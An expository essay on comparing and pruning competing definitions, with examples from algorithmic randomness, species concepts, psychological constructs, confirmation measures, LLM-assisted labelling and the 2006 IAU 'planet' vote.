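- It is Schnorr random if no such computable strategy keeps returning above a rising target, where the target grows without limit and a program can calculate it too.
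- It is Kurtz random if no computable strategy eventually stays above such a target for good.

Each definition implies the next weaker one. A computable strategy is a special case of one that a program can estimate from below, a strategy that keeps returning above the target wins, and a strategy that stays above the target also keeps returning above it. *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) lists the four from the weakest, Kurtz randomness, to the strongest, Martin-Löf randomness. None of the implications can be reversed. For instance, Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that some sequences defeat every computable strategy but are not Martin-Löf random, as *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) recounts.

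Schnorr objected that nobody could use some of the strategies in Martin-Löf's definition. A gambler who has only lower estimates never learns exactly how much to stake. Schnorr allowed only tests for which a program can calculate the exact probability of each set, as *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) explains. This makes the definition more concrete, but it loses the convenient universal test that Martin-Löf's definition has, a single test such that any sequence that passes it passes all the others. The theory of Schnorr's definition is also less well behaved in general.

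Kurtz randomness gives up much more. A Kurtz random sequence can contain runs of zeros so long that the proportion of zeros repeatedly climbs back above 99 percent. Betting on zeros makes money during these runs, but nobody can calculate when they will come, so no computable strategy keeps its capital above a rising target. Many mathematicians don't regard Kurtz randomness as a kind of randomness.

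An ordering like this doesn't show how large the differences are. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is, with probability 1, random on all four definitions, so no sample of tosses could distinguish them. The choice of definition matters only for what mathematicians can prove about random sequences.

Martin-Löf's definition is the most widely used, and its supporters often point out that tests, betting strategies and incompressibility all lead to it. A similar argument holds that the definitions of "computable function" capture the informal idea because they are equivalent. The philosopher Christopher Porter rejects this kind of argument in the case of randomness in a 2021 paper listed on PhilArchive. One reason to doubt it is that Schnorr randomness also has equivalent descriptions in terms of tests, betting and compression.

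In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter goes further and argues that no definition has been shown to be the one that captures the intuitive idea of randomness, and that capturing this idea is the wrong standard. He prefers to judge a definition by what it captures within mathematics. Many theorems hold for "almost every" point, and different definitions of randomness identify exactly the points where different theorems hold.

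For example, a function that never decreases has a slope at almost every point. If we consider only those functions that a program can calculate, the points where all of them have a slope are exactly the computably random ones (treating a number's binary digits as the sequence). Other theorems about slopes and averages correspond similarly to Martin-Löf, Schnorr and Kurtz randomness. Someone who kept only Martin-Löf's definition would need another way to describe the points in the first theorem. This seems a good reason to keep several definitions, at least for people who prove such theorems.

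### Forty-eight percent more species

The ordering of the randomness definitions holds for every sequence, but biologists can only find out how much the definition of "species" matters by counting species under each definition. In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under both a phylogenetic definition and another definition. Under a phylogenetic definition, a species is roughly the smallest group that shares an ancestry and differs from other groups in some inherited trait.

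Surveys that used a phylogenetic definition found 48 percent more species, and these species had smaller populations and ranges. This is roughly what one would expect from dividing the same organisms more finely. If 100 species become 148 and the number of animals stays the same, the average species has about a third fewer members. Some species may then fall below a threshold for being endangered without any decline in the total number of animals.

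The 48 percent figure is probably not a good estimate for all organisms. Biologists may be more likely to reclassify a group if they suspect that it contains hidden species, which would make the sample unrepresentative. Later surveys may also use better data, such as genetic data, which would reveal more species under any definition. Both problems would tend to make the effect of the definition look larger than it is. The comparison also combines several non-phylogenetic definitions, so it doesn't show how the phylogenetic definition compares with the one based on interbreeding.

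Later work supports the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. Richardson (2019), in *Subspecies definitions and legislation*, reports that the phylogenetic definition has greatly increased the apparent number of species and subspecies in some groups, but that other biologists have objected strongly to it.

Garnett and Christidis's *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* reviews laws on threatened species and finds that most laws and international conventions avoid defining a species. It concludes that conservation gives biologists no reason to change the definition. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, protects subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates as well as species. But a finer definition could affect conservation where governments or charities set priorities by counting species.

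### Asking a language model to apply a definition

One can avoid some of these problems by applying both definitions to the same cases with the same information, but doing this by hand takes a lot of work. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering Using Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to do it. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen traces the idea to a 1955 thought experiment in which Carnap imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of an individual, and asking it whether the definition applies.

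Allen's procedure has two steps:

1. The model receives a definition, the name of an entity and a summary of its Wikipedia page. The prompt asks it to argue that the entity fits the definition, using only the information in the definition.
2. The model then reads its own argument and answers "positive" or "negative". If it doesn't have enough information to be sure, the prompt tells it to answer "negative".

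Allen tried this with three definitions of "planet": one from the Oxford English Dictionary, the International Astronomical Union's draft of 16 August 2006, and its final definition of 24 August. The draft covered any nearly round body that orbits a star and is neither a star nor a moon. Pluto lost its status as a planet under the final definition. Allen tested the definitions on 100 entities from Wikidata, a public database. Half were listed there as planets, and the rest were other objects too small to be stars.

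The table compares the model's answers with Wikidata's lists. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Definition of "planet" | Listed planets rejected | Other objects accepted | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford English Dictionary | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Draft of 16 August | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Final version of 24 August | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

Allen measured how well each definition agreed with Wikidata, but his list of errors also shows how often the definitions disagreed with one another. The dictionary definition and the final version gave different answers for only two of the 100 entities, both icy bodies beyond Neptune, and the draft and the final version differed on one.

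These differences are implausibly small. Only eight known bodies satisfy the final definition, because it requires a planet to orbit the Sun. If GPT-4 had applied it literally, it would have rejected more than forty of the fifty listed planets, most of which must orbit other stars, but it rejected only one. The draft definition allows planets around other stars, so the two definitions should have disagreed on dozens of entities. GPT-4 apparently relied mostly on what it already took "planet" to mean, so its close agreement with Wikidata suggests that it was not following the definition.

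Allen ran the same test on three definitions of "woman", one of them by the philosopher Sally Haslanger. On her account, roughly, a woman is someone whom others regularly take to have bodily features linked to a female role in reproduction, and whom society subordinates for that reason. A short Wikipedia summary seldom shows whether someone meets these conditions, and GPT-4 had been instructed to answer "negative" when in doubt. But it judged that 48 of the 50 women met the definition. One of the two it rejected was Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, on the grounds that the description gave too little information. Allen counts this as the model's mistake, and it did misread one of Haslanger's conditions, but its final answer followed the instructions.

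Across both concepts, Allen attributed 12 of the 18 errors to Wikidata rather than to the model. He acknowledges that he was the only judge, used a single proprietary model, and did not test how prompt wording affected the results. He also reports that the method worked well with seven models in later research on correcting databases.

*Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023) treats a label as the result of both the guidelines and the model's prior knowledge. One way to separate the two is to give the model a definition that conflicts with the ordinary meaning, such as "a planet is a body with rings", and see whether its answers change to match. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so Allen's results are weak evidence of how current ones would do, but this check is easy enough to run every time.

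Another check is to have the model label the same cases twice under one definition. If the two sets of labels differ on, say, 5 cases in 100, a difference of 6 between two definitions means very little. In the study that labelled the Gab posts and chatbot replies under several specifications, a second model repeated the work as a similar check.

Using a language model can also make the definitions worse. According to *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), experts who labelled texts by hand used to ask whether a labour strike counts as a protest, or how many people have to be present, so analysts had to answer these questions in their definition. A language model will usually classify the texts without raising such questions, so analysts can easily leave them unanswered. If they do, the classification of borderline cases depends on the model, and any difference found between two definitions partly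 reflects how the model classified those cases.

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024), in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, suggest exposing bias in the typical examples people associate with a concept by studying the meanings that models have learned. This is reasonable, but it measures current usage, whereas a trade-off statement is about a proposed definition.

Allen also suggests describing an imaginary situation to the model along with the individual. One could then compare two definitions on cases that have never occurred, which philosophers often want to do. The model's answers about such cases would need checking at least as carefully as its answers about real cases, since no database lists the correct answers.

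### A template

A trade-off statement should specify five things:

1. the two definitions
2. the criterion on which they differ
3. the size of the difference, or the fact that it has no numerical size
4. the conditions under which it holds
5. the kind of support: a theorem, a logical ordering or a measurement

Comparing two definitions usually takes at least two such statements, one for a gain and one for a loss. The fact that one definition implies another, for instance, doesn't by itself show that either is better. The table applies the template to the examples above.

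| Definitions | Criterion | Difference | Conditions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity and error rate balance | False positive rates in the two groups | 20% and 5% under predictive parity; equal under error rate balance | Base rates 0.5 and 0.2; under predictive parity, PPV 0.8 and FNR 0.2 (all invented) | Theorem (Chouldechova) |
| The same two | Share of high-risk ratings that are right | Equal under predictive parity; 80% and 50% under error rate balance | Same base rates; under error rate balance, FPR and FNR 0.2 | The same theorem |
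| Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness | Which sequences count as random | Martin-Löf's definition admits strictly fewer; no numerical size | Infinite sequences of fair coin tosses | Logical ordering |
| Phylogenetic and other definitions of species | Number of species | 48% more under phylogenetic definitions | Published groups that biologists had classified both ways | Measurement (Agapow and colleagues) |

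A vague statement might be "The phylogenetic definition of species is more precise, but it inflates the number of species." This leaves out what the definition is being compared with, how it is more precise, and how much it raises the count. "Inflates" also implies that the lower number was correct.

A better version would be: "Unlike the interbreeding definition, the phylogenetic definition applies to organisms that reproduce without sex, which follows from the wording of the two definitions. It also leads biologists to recognise more species than non-phylogenetic definitions as a whole. Agapow and colleagues found 48 percent more species in groups that biologists had classified both ways in published work, though these groups were not a random sample and the surveys may have used different data." A critic could test the second claim by classifying a random sample of groups under both definitions,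 using the same data.

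## Removing definitions that add nothing

An author who adds a definition to a family has to compare it with all the others. Three definitions make three pairs, but ten make 45, which means 90 trade-off statements at two per pair. Few readers will get through that many, so the author has to find the definitions that readers can do without. Psychology is a well-documented example of a field that adds definitions much faster than it removes them.

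### Measures that nobody reuses

Psychologists study constructs, such as job satisfaction and self-esteem, which nobody can observe directly. They measure a construct, often with a questionnaire, and by choosing the questions they also decide what the construct's name will mean in their research.

*A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases covering about 30 years. It found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year, use most measures very few times, and are not moving towards common standards. According to Davies and Pickett, who work on behavioural science for the New Zealand government, the study counted 43,000 new measures since 1993, 53 percent of which have never appeared outside the paper that introduced them. In contrast, *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson,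 Hussey and colleagues, 2023) names seven measures, including the Beck Depression Inventory, that researchers have used more than 10,000 times each.

The online supplement to *A fragmented field* measures fragmentation with the Hill number of order 1, counting measures instead of species. For psychology as a whole the result is about 1,626, so usage is as spread out as if researchers used 1,626 measures equally often. The figure is 919 for personality and social psychology, 671 for industrial and organisational psychology (the study of people at work), and 132 for cognitive psychology. But *Read my lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) ranks industrial and organisational psychology as the most fragmented of five subfields, including these three. Both rankings may be right, depending on what "fragmented" means. A larger field tends to have a higher Hill number, whereas the index that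 Elson and colleagues use adjusts for the number of publications.

These figures show that psychologists rarely reuse measures, but not that the measures are redundant. A questionnaire for one unusual group of patients might appear in a single paper and duplicate nothing. Several measures of one construct can also be useful, just as several kinds of thermometer are. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, point out that researchers have to adapt measures to different languages, ages and cultures. They also argue that psychologists have good grounds for believing in general mental ability because so many different tests of it agree. These are good reasons to have many measures but weaker reasons to have many constructs. Their psychopathy example comes closer to justifying many constructs, since they say that each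 rival theory of psychopathy needs its own measure.

Bowling and colleagues worry more about constructs. Research on aggression at work began in the 1980s with "interpersonal conflict". From the late 1990s, researchers added "incivility", "abusive supervision", "social undermining" and "ostracism". Questionnaires for several of these include questions about social isolation, and bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict all correlate similarly with job satisfaction and well-being. But the additions also had benefits. "Abusive supervision", for instance, led researchers to compare aggression by supervisors with aggression by colleagues.

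Bowling and colleagues accept that a young field will produce too many constructs, and that this can help the field. Personality researchers once used "dependability", "prudence", "self-control", "will to achieve" and several other terms for what they now call conscientiousness, and the overlap between these terms helped them find the broader trait. This suggests that people should write definitions freely at first and remove the useless ones later. Bowling and colleagues think the second step is long overdue in the psychology of work, and they want journals to stop accepting new constructs until the field has a system for checking them.

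### Jingle and jangle

For about a century, psychologists have used the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name, and "jangle fallacy" for assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Pooling results from all 15 because they share a name risks a jingle fallacy, which is treating different things as the same because they have the same name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* describes two measures of "orderliness", one containing the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". Someone who is spontaneous may still keep track of their belongings. The paper's example of a jangle fallacy, which is treating similar things as different because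 their names differ, is "grit" and "conscientiousness". Bowling and colleagues mention a case from palaeontology, in which a supposed new dinosaur, *Dracorex hogwartsia*, turned out to be a young *Pachycephalosaurus*.

One can fix a jangle fallacy by dropping a name, which loses nothing, but fixing a jingle fallacy means keeping both concepts and telling them apart. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that organisational researchers focus on jangle because standard statistics can detect it, and so tend to merge concepts when they should clarify them. "Organisational justice", for example, covers the fairness of outcomes, of procedures, of personal treatment and of the explanations people receive. A researcher with only one score for justice could not report that workers accept how their employer sets pay but think the pay itself is unfair.

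The statistics can mislead in both directions, as Bowling and colleagues explain. Random error in two questionnaires lowers the correlation between them, so one construct under two names can look like two constructs. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not error. With invented numbers, if the observed correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.95, and the case for two constructs is much weaker. Conversely, people who fill in both questionnaires themselves may answer them in a similar style, which raises the correlation between constructs that really differ.

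Even a correlation close to 1 does not prove that two concepts are the same. Height and arm span, for example, are closely correlated, but a tailor needs to know both.

### Finding overlap with embeddings

Testing every pair of questionnaires on people would take an enormous amount of work, so Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata compare the wording instead. A language model turns each question and each construct name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In their 2023 talk *Item Embeddings Clarify the Structure of Personality*, they applied this method to 459 measures with more than 4,000 questions. In a 2025 article, they reported that embeddings can predict how measures correlate when people fill them in, detect jingle and jangle automatically, and suggest a classification with fewer constructs.

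*semanticfa* (2026), which describes a free software package, explains a version of the check step by step:

1. Average the embeddings of a measure's questions, and separately take the embedding of its name.
2. For each pair of measures, calculate how similar the two averages are and how similar the two names are.
3. If the two similarities differ by more than a threshold, flag the pair. Similar names with dissimilar questions suggest jingle, and dissimilar names with similar questions suggest jangle.

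For example, if two names have a similarity of 0.40 and their questions have a similarity of 0.85, the gap is 0.45 and the pair may be a case of jangle.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. When the package checked five scales with a threshold of 0.20, it flagged nothing. But all the similarities were close to the top of the range, so a gap of 0.20 was hard to reach, and we can conclude little about whether the scales overlap. Hartman mentions a different rule of thumb, which treats the most similar 20 percent of pairs as overlapping, but it would flag a fifth of the pairs even in a set with no redundancy.

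Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar meaning. *What are we really measuring?* warns that questions may seem to belong to one construct because they share vocabulary, or to different constructs because they don't. Hartman therefore uses embeddings to generate hypotheses about overlap, not to test for it. This caution applies even more to precise definitions, which may differ by a single word, as those of Carnap's two concepts of confirmation can. A high similarity score justifies comparing two definitions, but it is a poor reason to delete one.

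### Taxonomic inflation

Biologists have argued about whether a new definition can do harm even when it is not redundant. In 2004 Isaac and colleagues said that the number of recognised species was rising mainly because taxonomists, who classify organisms, were turning known subspecies into species rather than discovering new animals. They attributed this to a move from the interbreeding definition of a species to the phylogenetic one, and called the result "taxonomic inflation". Taxonomists made more of these changes in groups that were popular, rare or easy to study.

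According to Garnett and Christidis, the phylogenetic definition of species has become popular for groups such as primates, and its use greatly increases the number of species that meet the criteria for the Red List, the international list of threatened species.

Garnett and Christidis (2017), in *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation*, called the classification of complex organisms chaotic and proposed a system to govern changes to it. They claimed that the lack of such a system threatens efforts to protect biodiversity, damages the credibility of science and costs society money. *Taxonomy is not beholden to its dependencies* (2017) replied that taxonomy is an independent science, not a service that needs governing. Other taxonomists objected that species lists reflect hypotheses that researchers must be free to revise as new data come in.

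The taxonomists seem right that conservation is a bad reason to stop anyone from using a definition. The interbreeding and phylogenetic definitions classify real populations differently, so dropping one would lose information. But Garnett and Christidis are right that the confusion does harm. It is a case of jingle, with the word "species" used for two kinds of count, and an agency could prevent much of it by recording which definition each count uses. Isaac and colleagues thought a standard list might help but could not remove the uncertainty, which arises because species evolve.

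### Three questions to ask before cutting

A definition is worth keeping if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes:

- Does it give a different verdict on a case that matters?
- Does it support a law or an inference that the other definitions do not?
- Does it serve a purpose that the others leave unserved?

The question about verdicts is the easiest to answer, because one can apply the definitions to the same cases and count how often the verdicts differ. Information recoverability, the score for how well one set of labels predicts another, can help find pairs of definitions that need a closer look.

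Two definitions that give the same verdicts can still differ in the laws and inferences they support. Even if W. V. Quine's phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to exactly the same animals, a physiologist needs both, because having a heart explains why blood circulates and having kidneys explains how the body filters it. In psychology, Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends predicting which outside variables should correlate equally with two measures and which should not, then testing those predictions. If two constructs relate in the same way to everything anyone can think of, it is hard to see what the second one adds. This is true of the aggression constructs with similar correlations, at least for the outcomes researchers have compared.

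A definition can also be worth keeping because it is easier to use. Bowling and colleagues compare two theories of gravity. Einstein's is more accurate, but Newton's is accurate enough to send people to the moon and back, so an engineer may have no use for Einstein's. They apply the same reasoning to "employee engagement". An employer who already measures job satisfaction would probably gain little from measuring engagement too, even if a researcher could find some difference between them. The lambda calculus and Turing's machines define the same computable functions, so either is enough to say which functions are computable. But designers of programming languages draw on the lambda calculus, and Turing's machines make it easy to count the steps in a calculation.

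Elson and colleagues would require anyone introducing a new measure to answer such questions. They propose that journals ask for evidence, from a separate sample of people, that the measure is not redundant or that it improves predictions, preferably after comparison with many existing scales. This seems a reasonable burden in a field with 43,000 new measures. Someone proposing a family of five definitions can usually answer the questions in an afternoon.

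### Four cases out of 200

Suppose someone applies three definitions of "expert" to 200 people (the numbers are invented). Under definition 1, an expert is someone whose judgments in a field are reliably right. Definition 2 adds that the person can explain those judgments. Definition 3 requires a recognised qualification instead. Definitions 1 and 2 give different results for 4 people (2 percent), and definitions 1 and 3 give different results for 38 (19 percent).

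Definition 2 may be worth keeping even though it is nearly the same as definition 1. The 4 people who meet only definition 1 might be witnesses who are nearly always right but cannot say why. A court that lets lawyers question experts about their reasoning has to decide whether to hear such witnesses, so it has a good reason to keep both definitions. A farmer who wants someone to sort chicks by sex cares only whether the sorter is right, so definition 1 is enough.

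The 38 disagreements could matter less than the 4. If all 38 were people with old qualifications whom nobody would now consult, definition 3 would need some other justification. Counting disagreements helps in deciding which cases to read first, but one still has to read them. The 4 are also few enough that they could be labelling mistakes, which is worth checking.

Complete agreement would not prove that a definition is redundant either. If two definitions disagreed about 1.5 percent of all people, a random sample of 200 would contain no disagreement about one time in 20. At that rate, they would disagree about roughly 150 of 10,000 witnesses. Even a very large sample can miss a whole type of case, as the definitions of dimension show. A better method is to try to construct a case that satisfies one definition and not the other. If every attempt fails, one can try to prove that the definitions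 are equivalent. A proof would settle the question about verdicts but not the other two.

Finally, the order of removal matters. Each of two equivalent definitions is redundant only while the other remains, so one has to remove definitions one at a time and ask the questions again after each removal. Small differences also add up. If ten definitions form a chain in which each disagrees with the next on 4 of the 200 cases, the first and last may disagree on as many as 36. Hill numbers of neighbouring orders form such a chain. Deleting every definition that closely resembles its neighbour could leave only one when two or three are needed for the purposes at hand. It is safer to delete a definition only if it closely resembles one that will stay.

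## Naming the definitions and choosing one for a given use

When a term has several definitions, readers need to know which one a sentence uses. Carnap wrote "probability1" and "probability2" to mark the difference, and Chalmers's subscripts for "freedom" work the same way. The numbers have no connotations that could mislead readers. But readers have to remember which number goes with which definition, and people tend to drop the subscripts when they speak.

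### Subscripts, qualified words and new words

An author could instead reserve "probable" for one of Carnap's two meanings and "likely" for the other. But people use the two words interchangeably about both rain and dice, so readers would keep reading them in the everyday sense. Statisticians were also already using "likelihood" for a third quantity, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true.

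In later work Carnap wrote of "inductive" and "statistical" probability. Names like these are easier to remember because the adjective describes the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar names for the two concepts of confirmation, "absolute" (high probability) and "incremental" (raised probability).

A qualified word misleads if readers wrongly take it to name a subclass. A dwarf star is a star, but a dwarf planet is not a planet under the International Astronomical Union's (IAU) 2006 ruling. The IAU's announcement of the vote listed planets and dwarf planets as distinct classes (IAU 2006). Another resolution would have called the eight planets "classical planets", which would have left room to treat dwarf planets as planets of another kind. It failed, with 91 votes in favour and many more against.

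New words such as Carnap's "piscis" avoid this problem, but people have to learn them, and the word chosen may already have another meaning. In the IAU's draft of 16 August 2006, Pluto and similar planets were "plutons", a word geologists already used for a body of rock that solidified underground. A later proposal, "plutonian objects", failed by 183 votes to 186.

Retiring the old word, as Ereshefsky wants to do with "species", is the most thorough way to avoid confusing the definitions. It works only if nobody needs a general term, and laws that protect species would still need the word to have a meaning. For most families of definitions, it seems best to use qualified words in running text and subscripts in arguments where confusing two definitions would matter. Writers can then safely use the unqualified word for the vague explicandum, or where all the definitions agree.

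### From the shape of a die to the frequency of aces

Carnap's example of equivocation is an inference from the symmetry of a die to how often it will show an ace. It goes roughly like this:

1. All we know about this die is that it is a regular cube, which favours no face over another.
2. So each face has the same probability, and the probability of an ace is 1/6.
3. The probability of an ace is the relative frequency of aces in a long series of throws.
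4. So about one throw in six will show an ace.

The word "probability" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is true of probability1, the support that the evidence gives to a prediction, while step 3 is true only of probability2. The subscripts make it clear that step 4 doesn't follow.

In a later text, Carnap compares observers who know different things about a die. One knows only that it is a regular cube, so it would be unreasonable for him to bet more than one to five on any face. Another also knows that someone has loaded the die heavily in favour of one face, but not which face. The probabilities are the same for her, since her evidence gives her no reason to expect one face over another. But the four steps would lead her to conclude that all the faces will come up equally often, which she knows is false.

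Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loaded die shows its favoured face half the time and each of the others one time in ten. For this observer, the probability1 of an ace on the next throw is

(1/6 × 1/2) + (5/6 × 1/10) = 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

The frequency of aces, however, is either 1/2 or 1/10, not 1/6. If the first throw shows an ace, the die's frequencies stay the same, but the probability1 of another ace rises to 3/10 because the ace is now more likely to be the favoured face.

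One can argue from the shape of a die to a frequency only with a further premise, such as that uniform cubes thrown in the usual way have shown each face about equally often. People can test that premise by throwing dice. Whenever the subscript changes between two steps of an argument, the author has to supply a premise that connects the two concepts.

### Three measures of support

Separate names don't tell anyone which definition to use. Suppose someone wants to measure how much a piece of evidence E raises the probability of a hypothesis H. Three common measures are:

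- the difference, Pr(H | E) − Pr(H)
- the ratio, Pr(H | E) ÷ Pr(H)
- the odds ratio, which is the odds of H given E divided by the odds of H beforehand, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p).

The odds ratio equals the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false, so philosophers also call it the likelihood-ratio measure.

Now compare evidence that moves one hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 with evidence that moves another from 0.01 to 0.05.

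| Measure | From 0.5 to 0.9 | From 0.01 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 5 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | about 5.2 |

The first piece of evidence is stronger by the difference and the odds ratio, and the second is stronger by the ratio. But the odds ratio and the difference don't always rank evidence the same way. If the probability of the second hypothesis had risen from 0.01 to 0.10, the odds ratio would be 11 and the difference only 0.09.

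The best measure depends on its use. Imagine a bookmaker who hasn't heard the evidence and still sells bets at the old probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 if the first hypothesis is true costs $50 and is now worth $90, a gain of $40. The same ticket on the second hypothesis costs $1 and is worth $5, a gain of $4. Someone who can buy only one ticket should go by the difference and choose the first. But someone with $50 to spend on as many tickets as they like can expect $90 back from the first hypothesis and $250 from the second, so they should go by the ratio.

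A doctor who wants to know which of two tests is more informative needs the odds ratio. Suppose the numbers in the table come from positive results on two tests, the first given to a group in which half the patients have a disease and the second to a group in which 1 percent do. If the first test has the same error rates in both groups, a positive result on it would raise the probability for a patient in the second group from 0.01 to about 0.08, while a positive result on the second test raises it to 0.05. So a positive result on the first test is stronger evidence. Its probability ratio is lower only because a probability that starts at 0.5 can't more than double.

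### An argument that depends on the measure

In 1999 the philosopher Branden Fitelson showed that several published arguments about confirmation hold under some measures of it and fail under others. One is John Earman's 1992 treatment of irrelevant conjunctions. If a hypothesis entails the evidence, the evidence usually raises the probability of the hypothesis, but it also raises the probability of the hypothesis combined with an irrelevant claim. For example, seeing a raven supports "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". Earman argued that the combination at least gets less support than the hypothesis alone.

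We can test this with an example in which the evidence is that a card drawn from a pack is red, the hypothesis is that it is a heart, and the irrelevant claim is that a coin tossed in another room lands heads.

| Measure | "It is a heart" | "It is a heart, and the coin lands heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Odds ratio | 3 | about 2.3 |

Earman's claim holds for the difference and the odds ratio but not for the ratio. The ratio equals Pr(E | H) ÷ Pr(E), and if a hypothesis entails the evidence, Pr(E | H) is 1. Adding the coin changes neither number, so the ratio is the same for both hypotheses.

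According to Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), Fitelson's analysis of such cases gives strong grounds for preferring the likelihood-ratio measure. But Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, considers more measures and shows that none makes all the important arguments of this kind valid. So anyone who offers such an argument has to justify its measure on grounds other than that the argument needs it.

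For the same reason, people outside philosophy should choose a definition before they see the results. A researcher who already knows that one definition gives a striking result will probably find the reasons for that definition more convincing. Trying several definitions also makes a false result more likely. If a researcher tried five unrelated definitions, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, at least one would show it about 23 percent of the time. Definitions of one concept usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but normally still above 5 percent.

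As a precaution, a researcher can write down the definition, the reason for choosing it and the decision that the result will inform before applying the definition to the data. The results can still show that the definition was bad, as Carnap's psychologists found when theirs led to no laws. A researcher who changes the definition for that reason should also report the result under the original one.

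### Reporting the result under every definition

Sometimes an author can't choose a definition based on how the result will be used, because readers will use it in different ways or nobody yet knows its use. The author can then report the result under every definition in the family.

Researchers already do something similar for choices about data. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed "multiverse analysis", in which researchers repeat an analysis for every reasonable way of preparing the data. They applied it to a study of whether women's religious and political attitudes vary over the menstrual cycle. One of the choices was about a definition, whether a woman who was dating counted as single, in a relationship, or neither. In specification-curve analysis, developed by Uri Simonsohn and colleagues, researchers sort the results of all the reasonable analyses by size and plot them above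 the choices that produced them. They also test whether the results as a whole are stronger than chance would produce.

Requiring people to report results under several definitions can expose selective reporting. Suppose a nature reserve has ten species, one of them dominant, and the land outside has four equally common species, as in the earlier comparison of Hill numbers. The manager could truthfully announce that the reserve is two and a half times as diverse by species count. If the manager also had to publish the Hill numbers at orders 1 and 2, which are higher for the land outside, readers would see that the claim depends on giving rare species as much weight as common ones.

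The method doesn't show how the author chose the family of definitions, though. If the manager reported orders 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 2, the reserve would rank higher on four of the six definitions. Stating where the ranking reverses, here at an order of about 0.43, is more informative than counting the favourable results.

Reporting the result under every definition can also obscure the one that matters. If the reserve exists to prevent extinctions, order 0 is the right choice, and the other figures are not evidence that the reserve is failing. Agreement among the definitions does not show that a result is sound, because every figure relies on the same records and a surveyor's mistake can affect them all. Some definitions guarantee a result whatever the data. If "expert" means someone whose judgments in a field are reliably right, a study of whether experts judge better than other people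 will find that they do.

### The 2006 vote on "planet"

An institution may not be able to give several answers. An astronomer can describe Pluto under two definitions of "planet", but a committee that names new objects has to decide which naming procedure applies to each one.

*Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) traces the International Astronomical Union's ruling on "planet" to the problem of naming Eris, a body about the size of Pluto whose discovery was announced in 2005. The union had a procedure for naming small bodies but none for planets, so its leaders thought they had to decide whether Eris was a planet before anyone could name it.

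The draft definition of "planet" of 16 August 2006 would have given the Solar System 12 planets, with more to follow. Astronomers who study orbits objected because the draft ignored whether a body had cleared its orbit, and within about four days a group led mainly by them wrote the alternative that passed. Only just over 400 members were still there to vote. The resolution that made Pluto a dwarf planet passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

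Nobody counted the votes on the definition of "planet" itself. The union announced a great majority, and its president at the time, Ron Ekers, later said the resolution had passed comfortably. Owen Gingerich, who chaired the committee behind the earlier draft, remembered a margin of about six votes. He may have been thinking of the vote on "plutonian objects", which failed by three votes.

The International Astronomical Union's 2006 resolution settled which procedure it would use to name Eris and how many planets it recognises. A footnote lists the eight planets, so readers don't have to apply the criteria to identify them. In its announcement, the union described the resolution as the principal definition for its own usage, and it has worked for that purpose.

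The International Astronomical Union's vote on the definition of "planet" did not settle how planetary scientists use the word. Many of them prefer a geophysical definition. Roughly, it counts as a planet any body smaller than a star that is massive enough for its own gravity to make it round, whatever it orbits. On this definition Pluto and several moons are planets. Metzger and colleagues argue that planetary scientists have used the word this way since about 1960 and continued to after the vote. They also point out that Galileo needed a similar concept when he used the Moon's mountains to argue that the planets are changeable, geological worlds like the Earth.

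Metzger and colleagues are advocates, and one of them, Alan Stern, led the New Horizons mission to Pluto, so their account of how "planet" has been used needs an independent check. But they make a strong case that the International Astronomical Union could have changed its naming procedure instead of defining the word. Zoologists, for example, have naming rules that deliberately leave questions of classification open.

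The ruling also leaves out moons and any body that does not orbit the Sun. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) extends the union's terms to bodies that orbit other stars and still does not count Pluto as a planet. It also uses "planetary-mass body" for every round body smaller than a star, which gives geologists a name for the class they study. Its other new term, "satellite planet", is less helpful because, like a dwarf planet, a satellite planet in this sense is not a planet.

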